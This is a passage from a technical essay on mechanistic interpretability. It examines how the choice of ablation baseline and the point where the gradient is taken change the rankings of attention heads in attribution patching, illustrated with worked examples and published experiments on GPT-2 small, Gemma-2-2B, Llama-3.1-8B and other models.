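Head A ranks first under the zero baseline only because of its constant term, for which m · g = 2. Moving that constant, (4, 0), into the layer's bias would cut the head's zero-baseline score to 0.1 and put it last, without changing the other two columns. Head C's score disappears under the counterfactual baseline because both prompts contain the kind of sentence it responds to.

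Head B's counterfactual score is double its mean score because its mean lies halfway between its two outputs. If the reference data consisted of just these two prompts, that would be true of every head. Head C's mean would be (3, 0), its mean score would drop from 0.8 to zero, and the mean and counterfactual baselines would rank the heads in the same order. So the ranking under "the mean" depends on the reference data, even though the prompts and the gradient are fixed. (Li and Janson find that the choice of baseline also reorders the components of GPT-2 small when they measure ablation effects exactly.)

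With signed averages, head B's contributions on the two prompts would cancel under all three baselines. Published methods differ in how they average. *Conditional Co-Ablation* follows the original conventions of the methods it compares, so its gradient-times-activation score averages absolute values, while a rival method sums signed scores across the dataset and then takes the absolute value. Any gap between those two methods could come partly from the averaging.

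Head B's estimated effects cancel because the metric is "Mary" minus "John" on both prompts. If the metric is instead the correct name minus the incorrect one, its sign flips on the prompt where John is the right answer, and the gradient there becomes (−0.5, −1). The signed averages of the estimated effects for heads A, B and C are then −0.1, −1 and 0 under both the zero and mean baselines, and −0.2, −2 and 0 under the counterfactual baseline. The ranking is B, A, C under all three baselines.

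They agree because the gradients on the two prompts add up to zero, so m · E[g] is zero and the constants drop out. Nanda recommends running each pair of prompts in both directions for a related reason. In GPT-2 small, one bias raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", a third of the total logit difference on his example, and the swap cancels it. Gradients on real prompts are unlikely to cancel exactly, so a large constant will probably still affect the zero-ablation scores somewhat. But for tasks with this kind of symmetry, signed averaging over swapped pairs removes much of the problem without changing the baseline.

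### Which mean?

Besides its reference dataset, a mean needs a rule about token positions.

Which parts of the head's output count as normal depends on the dataset used to compute the mean. Replacing head C's output with its average over ordinary text removes its response to IOI sentences, while using its average over IOI prompts keeps that response. Li and Janson distinguish the mean over the task's own prompts from a counterfactual mean, such as Wang and colleagues' average over prompts with three unrelated names.

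A researcher can also choose the reference data so that the mean carries the opposite information. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sorts its prompts into low-count and high-count groups. It replaces the outputs of selected heads on a low-count prompt with their means over high-count prompts, and vice versa. Although the replacement is a mean, it behaves more like counterfactual patching. For head B, the average over all prompts is (0, 0) and gives a score of 1.0. If every prompt in the opposite group produced the same output as the twin in the example, the opposite-group mean would give 2.0, the counterfactual score. The paper reports the two directions separately because an average over both can hide a weak effect in one.

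The size of the reference set also affects the score. A mean over only a few prompts will be off by some error δ, which shifts every mean-ablation estimate by δ · g. Including the scored prompt in its own reference set pulls the mean towards h and shrinks the score. With N prompts in the set, the difference m − h is (N − 1)/N times what it would be with that prompt left out. This factor is 0.5 for two prompts and 0.999 for a thousand.

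A researcher can compute a separate mean for each token position or a single mean over all positions, and the choice can change the score. Suppose a head outputs one number per position, always 10 at the first of ten positions and 0 at the other nine, so its output carries no information about the text. With a separate mean for each position, replacing the output changes nothing and the score is zero. The pooled mean is 1, so replacing the output subtracts 9 at the first position and adds 1 at each of the others. The estimated effect is then −9 times the gradient at the first position plus the sum of the gradients at the other nine, which is zero only if the first gradient equals the average of the others.

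Many models start every prompt with the same special token. A head at the first position can attend only to that token, so its output there is identical on every prompt. Replacing each position's output with that position's own mean leaves this output unchanged. A mean pooled across positions replaces it with a value the head never produces there, and zero-ablation removes it.

Separate means for each position work best when all the prompts follow one template, so that the tenth token, for example, is always the repeated name. In ordinary text the tenth token could be anything, so the mean preserves only what the head writes because of the position itself. Prompts of different lengths also cause a problem, because the number of the final position, where the model produces its answer, varies between prompts. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* avoids this by replacing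 head outputs only at the final prompt position.

With a counterfactual baseline, the positions line up if the two prompts have the same number of tokens. Heads in these models can't attend to later tokens, so h′ equals h at every position before the first changed token. In the IOI pair, the first changed token is the second mention of the subject, which is the tenth token if the comma counts as one. The first nine tokens therefore contribute exactly zero to every head's score, even if the model needs a head's output there.

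## Where along the path from head to baseline should the gradient be taken?

The baseline sets the value that replaces a head's output, but the gradient can be taken at any point on the path from the original output to that value. The estimates so far mostly use the gradient from the unmodified run. The metric's slope may change along the path, so a gradient from another point can give a different score for the same ablation.

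Suppose the head's output moves in a straight line from h to b, and t is the fraction of the distance it has covered. The metric's slope at t is (b − h) · ∇M(h + t(b − h)), and the true effect of the ablation is the average of that slope over the whole path:

M(b) − M(h) = ∫₀¹ (b − h) · ∇M(h + t(b − h)) dt.

A first-order estimate uses the slope at one point, the linearization point, in place of the average.

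Suppose a gate x scales a head's output, the baseline is the zero vector, and the metric is M(x) = 2x − x². Removing the head moves x from 1 to 0 and lowers M from 1 to 0, so the head's true effect is 1. The slope of M is 2 − 2x. At x = 1 the slope is 0, so the gate-gradient score is zero even though the head matters. At x = 0 the slope is 2, which is twice the true effect. The average of the two slopes is 1, which is exactly right because the slope of a quadratic changes at a constant rate. The baseline is the same in every case, so the estimates differ only because the gradient is taken at different points.

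Syed and colleagues traced a curve like this in a real model that completes Python documentation. As they gradually moved the activation on one connection between two components from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric followed a concave curve, one that bends downwards. A concave curve lies below its tangent, so the straight-line prediction for M(b) from the clean end is too high in both cases. The slope there underestimates the effect in the quadratic example, where it hides a loss, but overestimated it in their model, where it exaggerated a small gain.

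Every head's path starts at the ordinary run, so a single backward pass gives the starting slope for all of them. The far ends differ, so averaging the slopes at both ends requires a separate run for each head, with that head ablated. The forward pass of that run already gives M(b), the exact value that the gradient is used to estimate. Points partway along the path also need a separate run for each head. If the goal is only the total effect of one head, exact ablation therefore takes less computation than a gradient from anywhere past the start of its path. Other linearization points save computation only when one run serves many heads at once, and such a run usually changes more than the linearization point.

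### Gradients on the clean run and on the corrupted run

The two directions of attribution patching seem to offer both ends of the path cheaply. They are noising, which Syed and colleagues use, and Nanda's original version, called denoising. For a head with clean output h and corrupted output h′, the estimates are

noising: (h′ − h) · g_clean

denoising: (h − h′) · g_corr

where g_clean and g_corr are the gradients on the two runs. The steps are equal and opposite, so it is tempting to treat the gradients as slopes at two ends of one path and average them.

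Noising and denoising follow different paths. The noising path ends at a clean run in which one head has its output from the corrupted run. The denoising path starts from the corrupted run, where the changed name has also altered every other component that depends on it, and ends at that run with one head restored. Noising therefore estimates the effect of damaging a head in a working model, while denoising estimates the effect of repairing a head while much else is still wrong.

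The two can disagree completely even when both are accurate. Take the earlier case in which either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Let x be 1 when the first head has its clean output and 0 when it has its corrupted output, let y do the same for the second head, and let the metric be

M = x + y − xy.

The slope with respect to x is 1 − y, which is 0 on the clean run and 1 on the corrupted run, so noising gives the first head a score of 0 and denoising gives it a score of 1. Both scores are exact because M is linear in x when y is fixed. Their average, ½, is not the effect of either intervention.

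If the model needs both heads, so that M = xy, the results reverse. Corrupting either head lowers M by 1, and restoring only one after both are corrupted leaves M at 0.

The choice between the two gradients therefore depends mainly on the question being asked. Kramár and colleagues describe denoising as a different use case, which tests whether an activation is sufficient to recover the behaviour rather than necessary for it. They chose noising because they had automated circuit discovery in mind, where the usual procedure corrupts more and more of the model. Nanda thinks both kinds of evidence are informative, but he considers showing that a component is sufficient much stronger evidence than showing only that it matters.

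In practice, the two gradients may still pick out similar heads. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, 2026) computed both for models that answer questions about images. Their metric was how strongly the residual stream pointed in a chosen direction, such as one that responds to questions about objects on top of each other. They found these directions with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into directions that people can hope to interpret. For the corrupted run, they replaced the input vectors for the image with an average over many images and left the text alone. They report that the top heads were "largely consistent" between the two methods.

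That is reassuring, but the evidence is a visual comparison of two maps of head scores, without a rank correlation. The metric also makes agreement easier than a logit difference would. Heads add their outputs directly to the residual stream, and Batra and colleagues' metric is a linear function of the residual stream, so part of the gradient at each head is the chosen direction itself, which is the same on both runs. Batra and colleagues also take absolute values at each token position, which removes the sign difference between h′ − h and h − h′. Only the part of the gradient that passes through later components can therefore make the two scores differ. A logit difference is measured at the end of the model, so its gradient passes through more layers and a final normalisation step.

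### A metric that is flat on the clean run

The clean run is an especially bad place to take the gradient when the metric is the KL divergence from the clean model's predictions. The gradient of this metric is zero there, so every estimate that uses it is also zero, however much damage the ablation does.

The metric in the quadratic example, 2x − x², equals 1 − (1 − x)². The term (1 − x)² behaves much like a KL divergence as a gate moves away from one, starting at zero with zero slope and then rising. So does any smooth measure of how far the output has moved from its unmodified value, such as the squared change in the logits.

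KL divergence works well as a metric for exact patching, and part of its appeal is that it applies to any task without requiring a choice of two answers to compare. It fails only when combined with a gradient taken on the clean run, where that gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the metric. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, keep KL divergence as an option and move the linearization point instead, computing gradients on inputs partway between clean and corrupted, where the predictions have changed and the gradient is no longer zero. In their experiments, they use KL divergence with this method and with exact patching, but not with ordinary attribution patching.

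A gradient from the corrupted run would generally avoid the problem too, since the predictions there differ from the clean ones. But it would estimate the effect of restoring a head rather than ablating it.

### Saturated attention

A metric can also be sensible overall but flat along the path of one component. Kramár and colleagues found this in the queries and keys inside attention heads. A head scores each position it can attend to by taking the dot product of the current position's query vector and that position's key vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one.

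If only one key changes, its attention weight follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Suppose the key's score relative to the other positions is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, so the head goes from attending almost entirely to this token to almost ignoring it. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, and multiplying it by the change of 12 gives a predicted fall of 0.03, about 3% of the real one. This effect, called saturation, produces false negatives, which are important components with low importance estimates.

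Kramár and colleagues compared the estimated ranking with the exact one on the open model Pythia-12B, using a pair of prompts about which country a city is in. Many queries and keys with large true effects ranked far too low in the estimate. In many of these cases, patching the query or key greatly changed the attention weights, as would be expected if saturation caused the errors.

Their correction recomputes the softmax exactly and makes the linear approximation afterwards. For a query, the steps are:

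1. Save the query from the corrupted run.
2. Combine it with the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives the attention weights that patching this query would produce.
3. Subtract the clean attention weights.
4. Multiply the difference by the gradient of the metric with respect to the attention weights, and add up the products.

In the sigmoid example, the estimate would then use the full change of −0.995. The correction is more complicated for keys, because one key affects the attention weights at every later position. Kramár and colleagues give an efficient way to do it, and correcting all the queries and keys in the model takes less computation than two forward passes. The gradient still comes from the clean run, but it no longer passes back through the softmax that caused the problem.

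Saturation affects a head's output h less directly. The head applies its own softmax before producing h, so that softmax doesn't affect the estimate for patching h. But later heads may use h to form their queries and keys. If their attention is saturated, the gradient that reaches h through those queries and keys is close to zero, and h · g can miss an effect that depends on changing where a later head attends. The correction for queries and keys doesn't fix this, because it recomputes only the softmax immediately after the patched vector.

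Kramár and colleagues apply a similar idea to the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, patching each neuron after its activation function instead of before. This choice doesn't change the result of exact patching, but it makes the metric more nearly linear in the patched value.

The full method, AtP*, also deals with cancellation. A component can affect the metric both directly and through later layers, and these two effects may have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.9975 = 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. A component can therefore get a very low score even though each part of the estimate is fairly accurate.

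To catch these cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. Blocking a layer that carries much of the indirect effect breaks up the cancellation. They then average the absolute values of the estimates. The extra passes help less when a researcher averages over many pairs of prompts, since the cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full method for a single pair of prompts, and only the softmax correction for attention components over a larger set.

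### Averaging gradients along the path

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points instead of taking it at one. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced it in 2017 to measure how much each part of a model's input contributes to its output. For one attention head, a researcher would run the model with the head's output set to several points between h and b, compute the gradient at each, average them, and multiply by b − h. As the number of points grows, the result approaches the integral of the slope, which equals the exact patching effect.

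There is little reason to average gradients over several points on the path if only the total effect matters. Five points take five forward and five backward passes per head, while exact patching takes one forward pass. The extra computation gives each token position its own share of the effect, and the shares add up to the exact total. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with eight billion parameters or more, and they propose a correction based on second derivatives instead.

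Hanna and colleagues compute integrated gradients with much less computation by moving all components from corrupted to clean together. Their method, EAP-IG, scores connections between components, but the same calculation works for head outputs. It mixes the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, for example 20% clean and 80% corrupted, and runs the model on the blend. A single backward pass then gives the gradient at every component. Hanna and colleagues use five blends, at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean, and multiply each component's average gradient by the difference between its corrupted and clean activations. The number of runs stays at five however many components there are. With only one blend, the clean prompt itself, the method is ordinary attribution patching.

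The drawback of this saving is that a blended prompt partly corrupts all the other heads as well, so the gradients aren't taken along any one head's own path to its baseline.

Suppose both heads in the two-head example move together from corrupted to clean, so that x = y = t. When either head is enough, the metric along this joint path is 2t − t², the same quadratic as before, and the slope with respect to the first head is 1 − t. When the model needs both heads, that slope is t. The slope averages ½ along the path in both cases.

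| What the score measures for one head | Either head is enough | Model needs both heads |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from corrupting it alone | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from restoring it alone | 1 | 0 |
| Its share along the joint path | ½ | ½ |

Joint integration gives the same answer for two models in which damaging a head has opposite results. In both models, it divides the effect of changing both heads, which is 1, between the two heads. Using more steps would not turn these shares into the effects of patching each head individually.

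In a real transformer, even the division isn't exact. The shares are guaranteed to add up for the token vectors because those move in a straight line, but a head's output on a half-clean prompt need not be halfway between h and h′. Heads in different layers also depend on each other, so the same effect can appear in the scores of both an early head and a later head that passes it on.

Still, the joint path may suit circuit discovery better than the clean-run gradient. Hanna and colleagues judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how well the model still does the task when they corrupt every connection outside the circuit. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from ordinary attribution patching, and on many tasks more so. They were looking for circuits with 1–2% of the model's 32,491 connections, so the test corrupts nearly the whole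 model. A score computed with everything else clean is a poor match for that test. In the example where either head is enough, noising gives both heads a score of zero. A researcher who therefore dropped both would lose the behaviour entirely. The joint path gives each head ½, so the researcher would probably keep them.

This is only a plausible explanation for the better circuits. Exact patching has the same limitation, because it also corrupts one connection at a time, but its circuits were sometimes more faithful than those from either gradient method.

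An intermediate option is a method by Marks and colleagues that interpolates between the outputs of components instead of between the input vectors. The compute it needs grows with the number of layers. Hanna and colleagues found that it performed about as well as their own method.

### The midpoint

If only one gradient is used, there is a mathematical case for taking it at the midpoint of the path. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) analyzes copying the whole residual stream vector at one location from one run into another. It proves that the gradient halfway between the old and new vectors predicts the effect with an error of third order in the size of the change. Ordinary attribution patching, which uses the gradient at the starting point, generally has a second-order error. Halving a small change therefore divides the midpoint error by about eight, but the starting-point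 error by only about four.

This is because the two ends are equally far from the midpoint in opposite directions, so curvature changes the metric by the same amount at both ends and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The argument holds for any smooth function along a straight line, so it applies to head outputs as well. The midpoint is a gate value of 0.5 for zero-ablation and the head output halfway to the mean for mean-ablation.

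The midpoint slope is exactly right in the quadratic example. But third-order accuracy only ensures a good estimate for small changes, and ablations can be large. The midpoint estimate can be badly wrong for a sigmoid like the one in the attention example.

| Where the slope comes from | Predicted loss for 2x − x² | Predicted fall in attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 0 | 0.03 |
| Baseline end | 2 | 0.03 |
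| Average of the two ends | 1 | 0.03 |
| Midpoint | 1 | 3.00 |
| Average of five evenly spaced points | 1 | 1.00 |
| True value | 1 | 1.00 |

The gradient at the midpoint of the path gives an estimate three times too large, because the sigmoid is steepest there. It implies that the attention weight falls by 3, which is impossible because the weight must stay between zero and one. The gradients at the two ends also give poor estimates, because both ends are on flat parts of the curve, and averaging them doesn't help. Five points, at the centres of five equal segments of the path, are enough to sample both the flat parts and the steep part.

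Tanyel and Ayvaz also identify a case in which the clean and corrupted gradients are taken at the two ends of one path. They call a set of locations a complete cut if every difference between the two prompts must pass through it to reach the output. One example is the residual stream at all positions after a given layer, when the prompts have the same length. Another is the last layer's output at the final position. Replacing the clean values at a complete cut with the corrupted ones makes the rest of the clean run identical to the corrupted run.

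If the test set contains each pair in both directions, averaging the estimates at the final position amounts to the trapezoid rule, which uses the slopes at both ends. Its error is about twice the midpoint error and has the opposite sign. Simpson's rule cancels most of both errors by giving the trapezoid estimate a weight of one third and the midpoint estimate a weight of two thirds. For M(x) = x³, where the true difference is 1, the average of the end slopes is 1.5, the midpoint slope is 0.75, and the weighted combination is exactly 1.

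The changed name normally reaches the output through other heads and the residual stream as well as through the head being scored, so averaging that head's clean-run and corrupted-run scores mixes two interventions.

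## Which heads rise or fall in the ranking when the baseline changes?

Heads that write nearly the same vector on every prompt usually fall in the ranking when a researcher switches from a zero baseline to a mean or a corrupted input. Heads that carry the detail that differs between two paired prompts usually rise. For many other heads, the rank depends on which texts supply the mean and on what the corrupted prompt changes. The clearest evidence comes from exact ablations, which use no linear approximation, so any disagreement between rankings is due to the baseline.

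### Six baselines on one task

In 2024, Li and Janson ablated the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI prompts, using six baselines. They measured the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, so a head that makes the correct name less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely.

The baselines included zero, the mean output over IOI prompts, and the output on another IOI prompt drawn at random. Two others used counterfactual prompts, in which random, distinct names replace the originals so that no name occurs twice. One was the output on one such prompt, and the other was the mean over them.

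The sixth was their own optimal ablation, with a constant b* fitted to the task's prompts:

b* = argmin_b E[KL(intact predictions ‖ predictions with b)].

Here argmin_b means the value of b that makes the average loss smallest. In theory, zero, mean and resample ablation can't have a lower average loss than this value gives. The zero vector and the mean are possible values of b. Resample ablation picks a value at random each time, so its average loss can't be lower than that of the best single value.

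| Baseline | Average loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 | 100% |

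Zero-ablation is the outlier in the ranking. If the scores under two baselines follow a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, its rank correlation of 0.59 means that about 71% of all pairs of components come in the same order under both. The figure is about 82% for mean-ablation and about 87% for optimal ablation, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The average damage from ablation is a poor guide to how heads are ranked. Zero and resample ablation do almost the same damage on average, but the resample ranking is much closer to the counterfactual one. This would be expected if only zero-ablation removes the constant part of a component's output, and removing it adds a large penalty for some components but not for others.

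When Li and Janson zeroed a component, they did not zero it at the first token position. That position holds the same padding token on every prompt, and heads often attend to it when nothing else in the text stands out. Zeroing it too would have removed more constant output.

Resampling can raise the loss by much more than the missing information alone would. Suppose a model has two possible inputs and two possible answers, and relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. Without the component's information, a sensible model would give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If resampling instead supplies the component's output from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite, even though both ablations delete the same information.

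The baseline also matters most where the effects are large. For the median component, optimal ablation causes 88.9% as much loss as counterfactual patching, but averaged over all components it causes only 12% as much. Both figures can hold only if one half of the components accounts for about 87% or more of the total counterfactual loss, and optimal ablation's well-chosen constant causes far less loss in that half than counterfactual patching does.

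Li and Janson interpret the correlation of 0.907 as a sign that optimal ablation and counterfactual patching both isolate the loss of information. That is reasonable, but counterfactual patching is only the reference they chose, and nobody knows the true ranking. The correlations also combine heads with MLP blocks, and they weight a component with almost no effect the same as one at the top of the list. We therefore can't tell from a correlation of 0.59 how many of the ten most important heads would change.

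Optimal ablation can also miss a head's importance. Because the constant is fitted to IOI prompts, it can supply any information they all share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. A head that only recognises this will look unimportant.

### Heads that recognise a number

A 2023 experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows the same blind spot with counterfactual patching. They prompted GPT-2 small with text of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is between 0 and 100. The model tends to continue with a round number somewhat larger than N.

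They replaced the output of each of the 144 heads, one at a time, with that head's output on an altered prompt, leaving everything else intact. In one version, the altered prompt contained a different number. In another, they added random noise to the vector for the number, so that it might no longer represent a number. They also zeroed each head for comparison. The metric was again KL divergence, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts.

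The baseline that used a different number implicated fewer heads than the one that used noise. Heads 5.6 and 6.1 (layer 5, head 6 and layer 6, head 1, counting from zero) were among those that dropped out.

| Head | KL, noise | KL, different number | Chance of a numerical completion, noise | Chance of a numerical completion, different number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
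| 6.1 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 83.9% | 88.3% |

The intact model continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Noise lowers that chance by four to six percentage points for both heads, while substituting a different number barely changes it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues speculate that the two heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. If so, their outputs are much the same for 35 as for 72, and swapping one number for the other can't reveal their role.

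Head 5.6 probably also carries a little information about the specific number. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked only at how the model divides its probability among numerical completions, the KL divergence for this head was 0.006 with noise and 0.008 with a different number, so the different number probably removes this information at least as well as the noise does.

Other heads carry most of that detail. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues patched every head except 9.1 and 8.8, the model still recovered 72.8% of the measured behaviour. When they kept eight heads, it recovered 98.0%. A researcher studying how GPT-2 uses the value of N would want these heads at the top of the ranking.

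Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that patching with a matched prompt gives sparser results than either noise or zero-ablation. They suggest that zeroing a head disrupts later heads that normally read a nonzero output from it. But they say that, without a known right answer, nobody can tell which of the three results best represents the model's real mechanism. Recognising that the token is a number is part of how the model completes the prompt, so a list that leaves out heads 5.6 and 6.1 is sparser partly because it covers less of that process.

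### A head whose effect vanished

A 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, produced a sharper disagreement. One independent researcher tested a single layer, and the effect sizes come from one run, so the result is best read as an example that doesn't show how often such disagreements occur.

The metric was the strength of one feature in a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream after layer 12. The feature responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. Each of the 2,000 test prompts had a random beginning, then two tokens A and B, a short gap, and A again, so that B was the natural continuation. The researcher ablated the heads in layer 12 one at a time.

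| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature, zero-ablation | Change in the feature, mean-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

With zero-ablation, head 3 ranks far ahead of the others, and the researcher had half-drafted a report of a circuit in which one head drives one feature before trying mean-ablation. With mean-ablation, none of the heads in the table lowers the feature, and head 2 moves from last place to first when the heads are ranked by the size of their effects.

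However, ablating head 6 with either method reduced a different feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30%.

The researcher blames zero-ablation, because head outputs are never exactly zero in training. A simpler possible explanation is that part of head 3's output is constant and points towards the feature. Each head in layer 12 adds its output to the residual stream that the autoencoder reads, so this constant part would raise the feature's activation by a fixed amount on every prompt. Zero-ablation would remove that amount, while mean-ablation would keep it.

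But the result doesn't prove that head 3 has nothing to do with repetition. The mean came from the same test prompts, and every one of them contains a repeated token. A head that signals "something here has occurred before" on all of them could pass part of that signal into its own mean, and mean-ablation would then leave it in place. (Pooling the mean over all token positions would dilute the signal.)

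A mean over prompts without repetition would help separate the two explanations. If the feature remained after that ablation, head 3 would be contributing only a constant. If the feature mostly disappeared, the head would be detecting repetition, and the original mean would have hidden this.

### Where zero and the mean agree

Several larger experiments have found that the choice between a zero baseline and a mean baseline made little difference.

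*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* identified five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It zeroed many random groups of heads and worked out which heads best explained the lost accuracy. It then removed the five heads in both ways.

| Test | Loss of accuracy, zero-ablation | Loss of accuracy, mean-ablation |
|---|---|---|
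| GSM8K | 40.6 points (± 6.8) | 36.3 points (± 5.9) |
| Arithmetic | 60.2 points (± 4.3) | 55.4 points (± 9.4) |
| General language benchmarks | 1.0 point (± 0.8) | 1.0 point (± 0.5) |

The differences between the columns are smaller than the spread between runs. Zeroing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by only about 6 points, so both methods found a real effect.

Two heads, head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15, account for most of the loss. Earlier research on arithmetic found that head 21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and head 13 to the second, so their outputs must depend heavily on the problem. The average of each head's output over many problems therefore contains little that would help with any particular one, which is likely why replacing the output with that average is almost as bad as deleting it.

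The comparison is also one-sided because the paper chose the five heads after finding that zeroing them hurt performance, then checked that mean-ablating them hurt it too. This can show that heads ranked high under zero ablation still rank high under mean ablation, but it misses any that rank high only under mean ablation. It also doesn't compare the order of the five heads under the two baselines.

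The same paper describes other heads for which the baseline could matter much more. It calls them universal heads because zeroing any one of them damages several unrelated abilities. Zeroing head 31 in layer 0 of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by 47.0 points on coding tests and 13.2 points on general benchmarks.

Head 31 attends overwhelmingly to the special token at the start of the prompt. That token is always the same, and a first-layer head reads its vector before any other layer has added to it. A first-layer head that attended only to this token would write the same vector at every position of every prompt, so mean-ablating it would change nothing. Head 31 gives some attention to other tokens, and the model could depend on that small remainder, so mean-ablation would be worth testing. The paper reports only zero-ablation for its universal heads.

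*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the two baselines on a larger scale, but for whole circuits. It covers five models with up to four billion parameters and six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. In each model, the researchers ablated each task's circuit and measured the loss of accuracy on all six tasks, for 36 combinations per model and 180 in all.

The losses under zero-ablation and mean-ablation had a correlation of 0.97. The researchers also measured how much more damage it does to ablate a task's circuit than a random set of similar components, as a fraction of the model's normal accuracy. For circuits found with EAP-IG, this difference averaged 0.56 with zero-ablation and 0.59 with mean-ablation. Both methods supported their main conclusion that ablating another task's circuit usually does about as much damage as ablating the task's own.

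This is good evidence that claims about these circuits don't depend on the baseline. It is much weaker evidence about single heads, because the circuits include both heads and MLP blocks, and MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits' components in the two Gemma models. Both tests also used the same circuits, so the correlation doesn't show whether a search using another baseline would have selected the same components. Agreement was weaker for circuits of individual MLP neurons, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.80 for the two search methods, although stricter rules for including a neuron raised both.

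The distribution of values inside attention heads gives us reason to expect zero and mean baselines to agree much of the time. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama plotted the values of "attention neurons" in the language model RoBERTa, which are the individual numbers in a head's weighted average before the output projection. Most were distributed roughly symmetrically around zero, and when a number's mean is zero, zero-ablation and mean-ablation are the same operation.

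They then removed a random half of the attention neurons from several models and measured how often each model still predicted the right token.

| Replacement value | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% |
| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Resampled | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% | 16.1–24.8% |

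Zero did slightly more damage than the mean in all three models, but resampling was far worse than either. (Pochinkov and colleagues took the resampled values from runs on random characters, random tokens or generated text, which is harsher than drawing another ordinary input.)

Changing the baseline can make little difference on average but still make a large difference for a few heads. Pochinkov and colleagues found a minority of neurons that are not centred on zero, including some with two common values, both nonzero. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 neurons, which its output matrix combines, so a few neurons far from zero can give the whole head a large constant output. If such neurons are concentrated in certain heads, most heads will keep roughly the same rank when the baseline changes and a few will move a lot. This effect would barely show up in an experiment that removes random neurons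 from every head at once.

There is a slight hint of this in the results for OPT. Across random selections of neurons, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.8 points when the neurons were set to zero, 1.8 when set to their mean and 0.2 when set to their most common value. The larger spread under zero-ablation would make sense if a few off-centre neurons caused much of the damage, but there were only three selections, so it could easily be chance.

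### The same change in gradient scores

Changing the baseline can affect gradient scores and exact ablations by different amounts. Exact zero-ablation includes any disruption that an out-of-distribution value causes in later layers. A gradient taken on the clean run misses this disruption, so the difference between its zero-baseline and mean-baseline scores is only the first-order effect of removing the head's mean output.

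*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) set up an early comparison of this kind. It introduced ACDC, a method that goes through a model's connections one by one and removes those whose ablation changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. To compare ACDC with the head score from Michel and colleagues, the researchers had to give both methods the same baselines. They used a gate that, when closed, replaces the head's output with its corrupted output, and kept zero as an alternative baseline.

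Besides changing the baseline, this version uses a task metric in place of the loss and scores other components as well as heads. Either change alone can reorder the heads, so comparing this version's ranking with one from the original pruning score does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

The paper also reports ACDC results for both baselines on induction, the task of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. At the same threshold, both searches kept the three heads that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had identified in a small model. Two are induction heads, which attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. The third is a previous-token head, which records the preceding token at each position. All three depend on the specific tokens in the prompt, so it isn't surprising that both searches kept them. The searches used exact ablations of connections,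 or edges, so the result doesn't show that gradient scores for heads would agree as well between baselines.

Li and Janson compared four baselines in more detail, for edges. For each baseline, they looked for a small set of edges that could perform IOI while the baseline replaced the values of all other edges. They gave each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges a gate that slides between the normal value and the baseline, and trained the gates by gradient descent. They computed the gradients at many random, partly closed gate settings, not just on the intact model.

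With 1,000 edges left in place, the loss with optimal constants was 32% lower than with counterfactual values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. If the loss with resampled values is set to 100, the loss is about 32 with means, 18 with counterfactual values and 12 with optimal constants. The four baselines rank in the same order as they did for single components.

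The baseline also changes how an existing circuit compares with alternatives. Researchers had worked out circuits for IOI and Greater-Than by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the handmade circuit's for IOI and 42% lower for Greater-Than. Under the other three baselines, the search found circuits with fewer edges than the handmade ones and losses 84–85% lower for IOI and 70–84% lower for Greater-Than.

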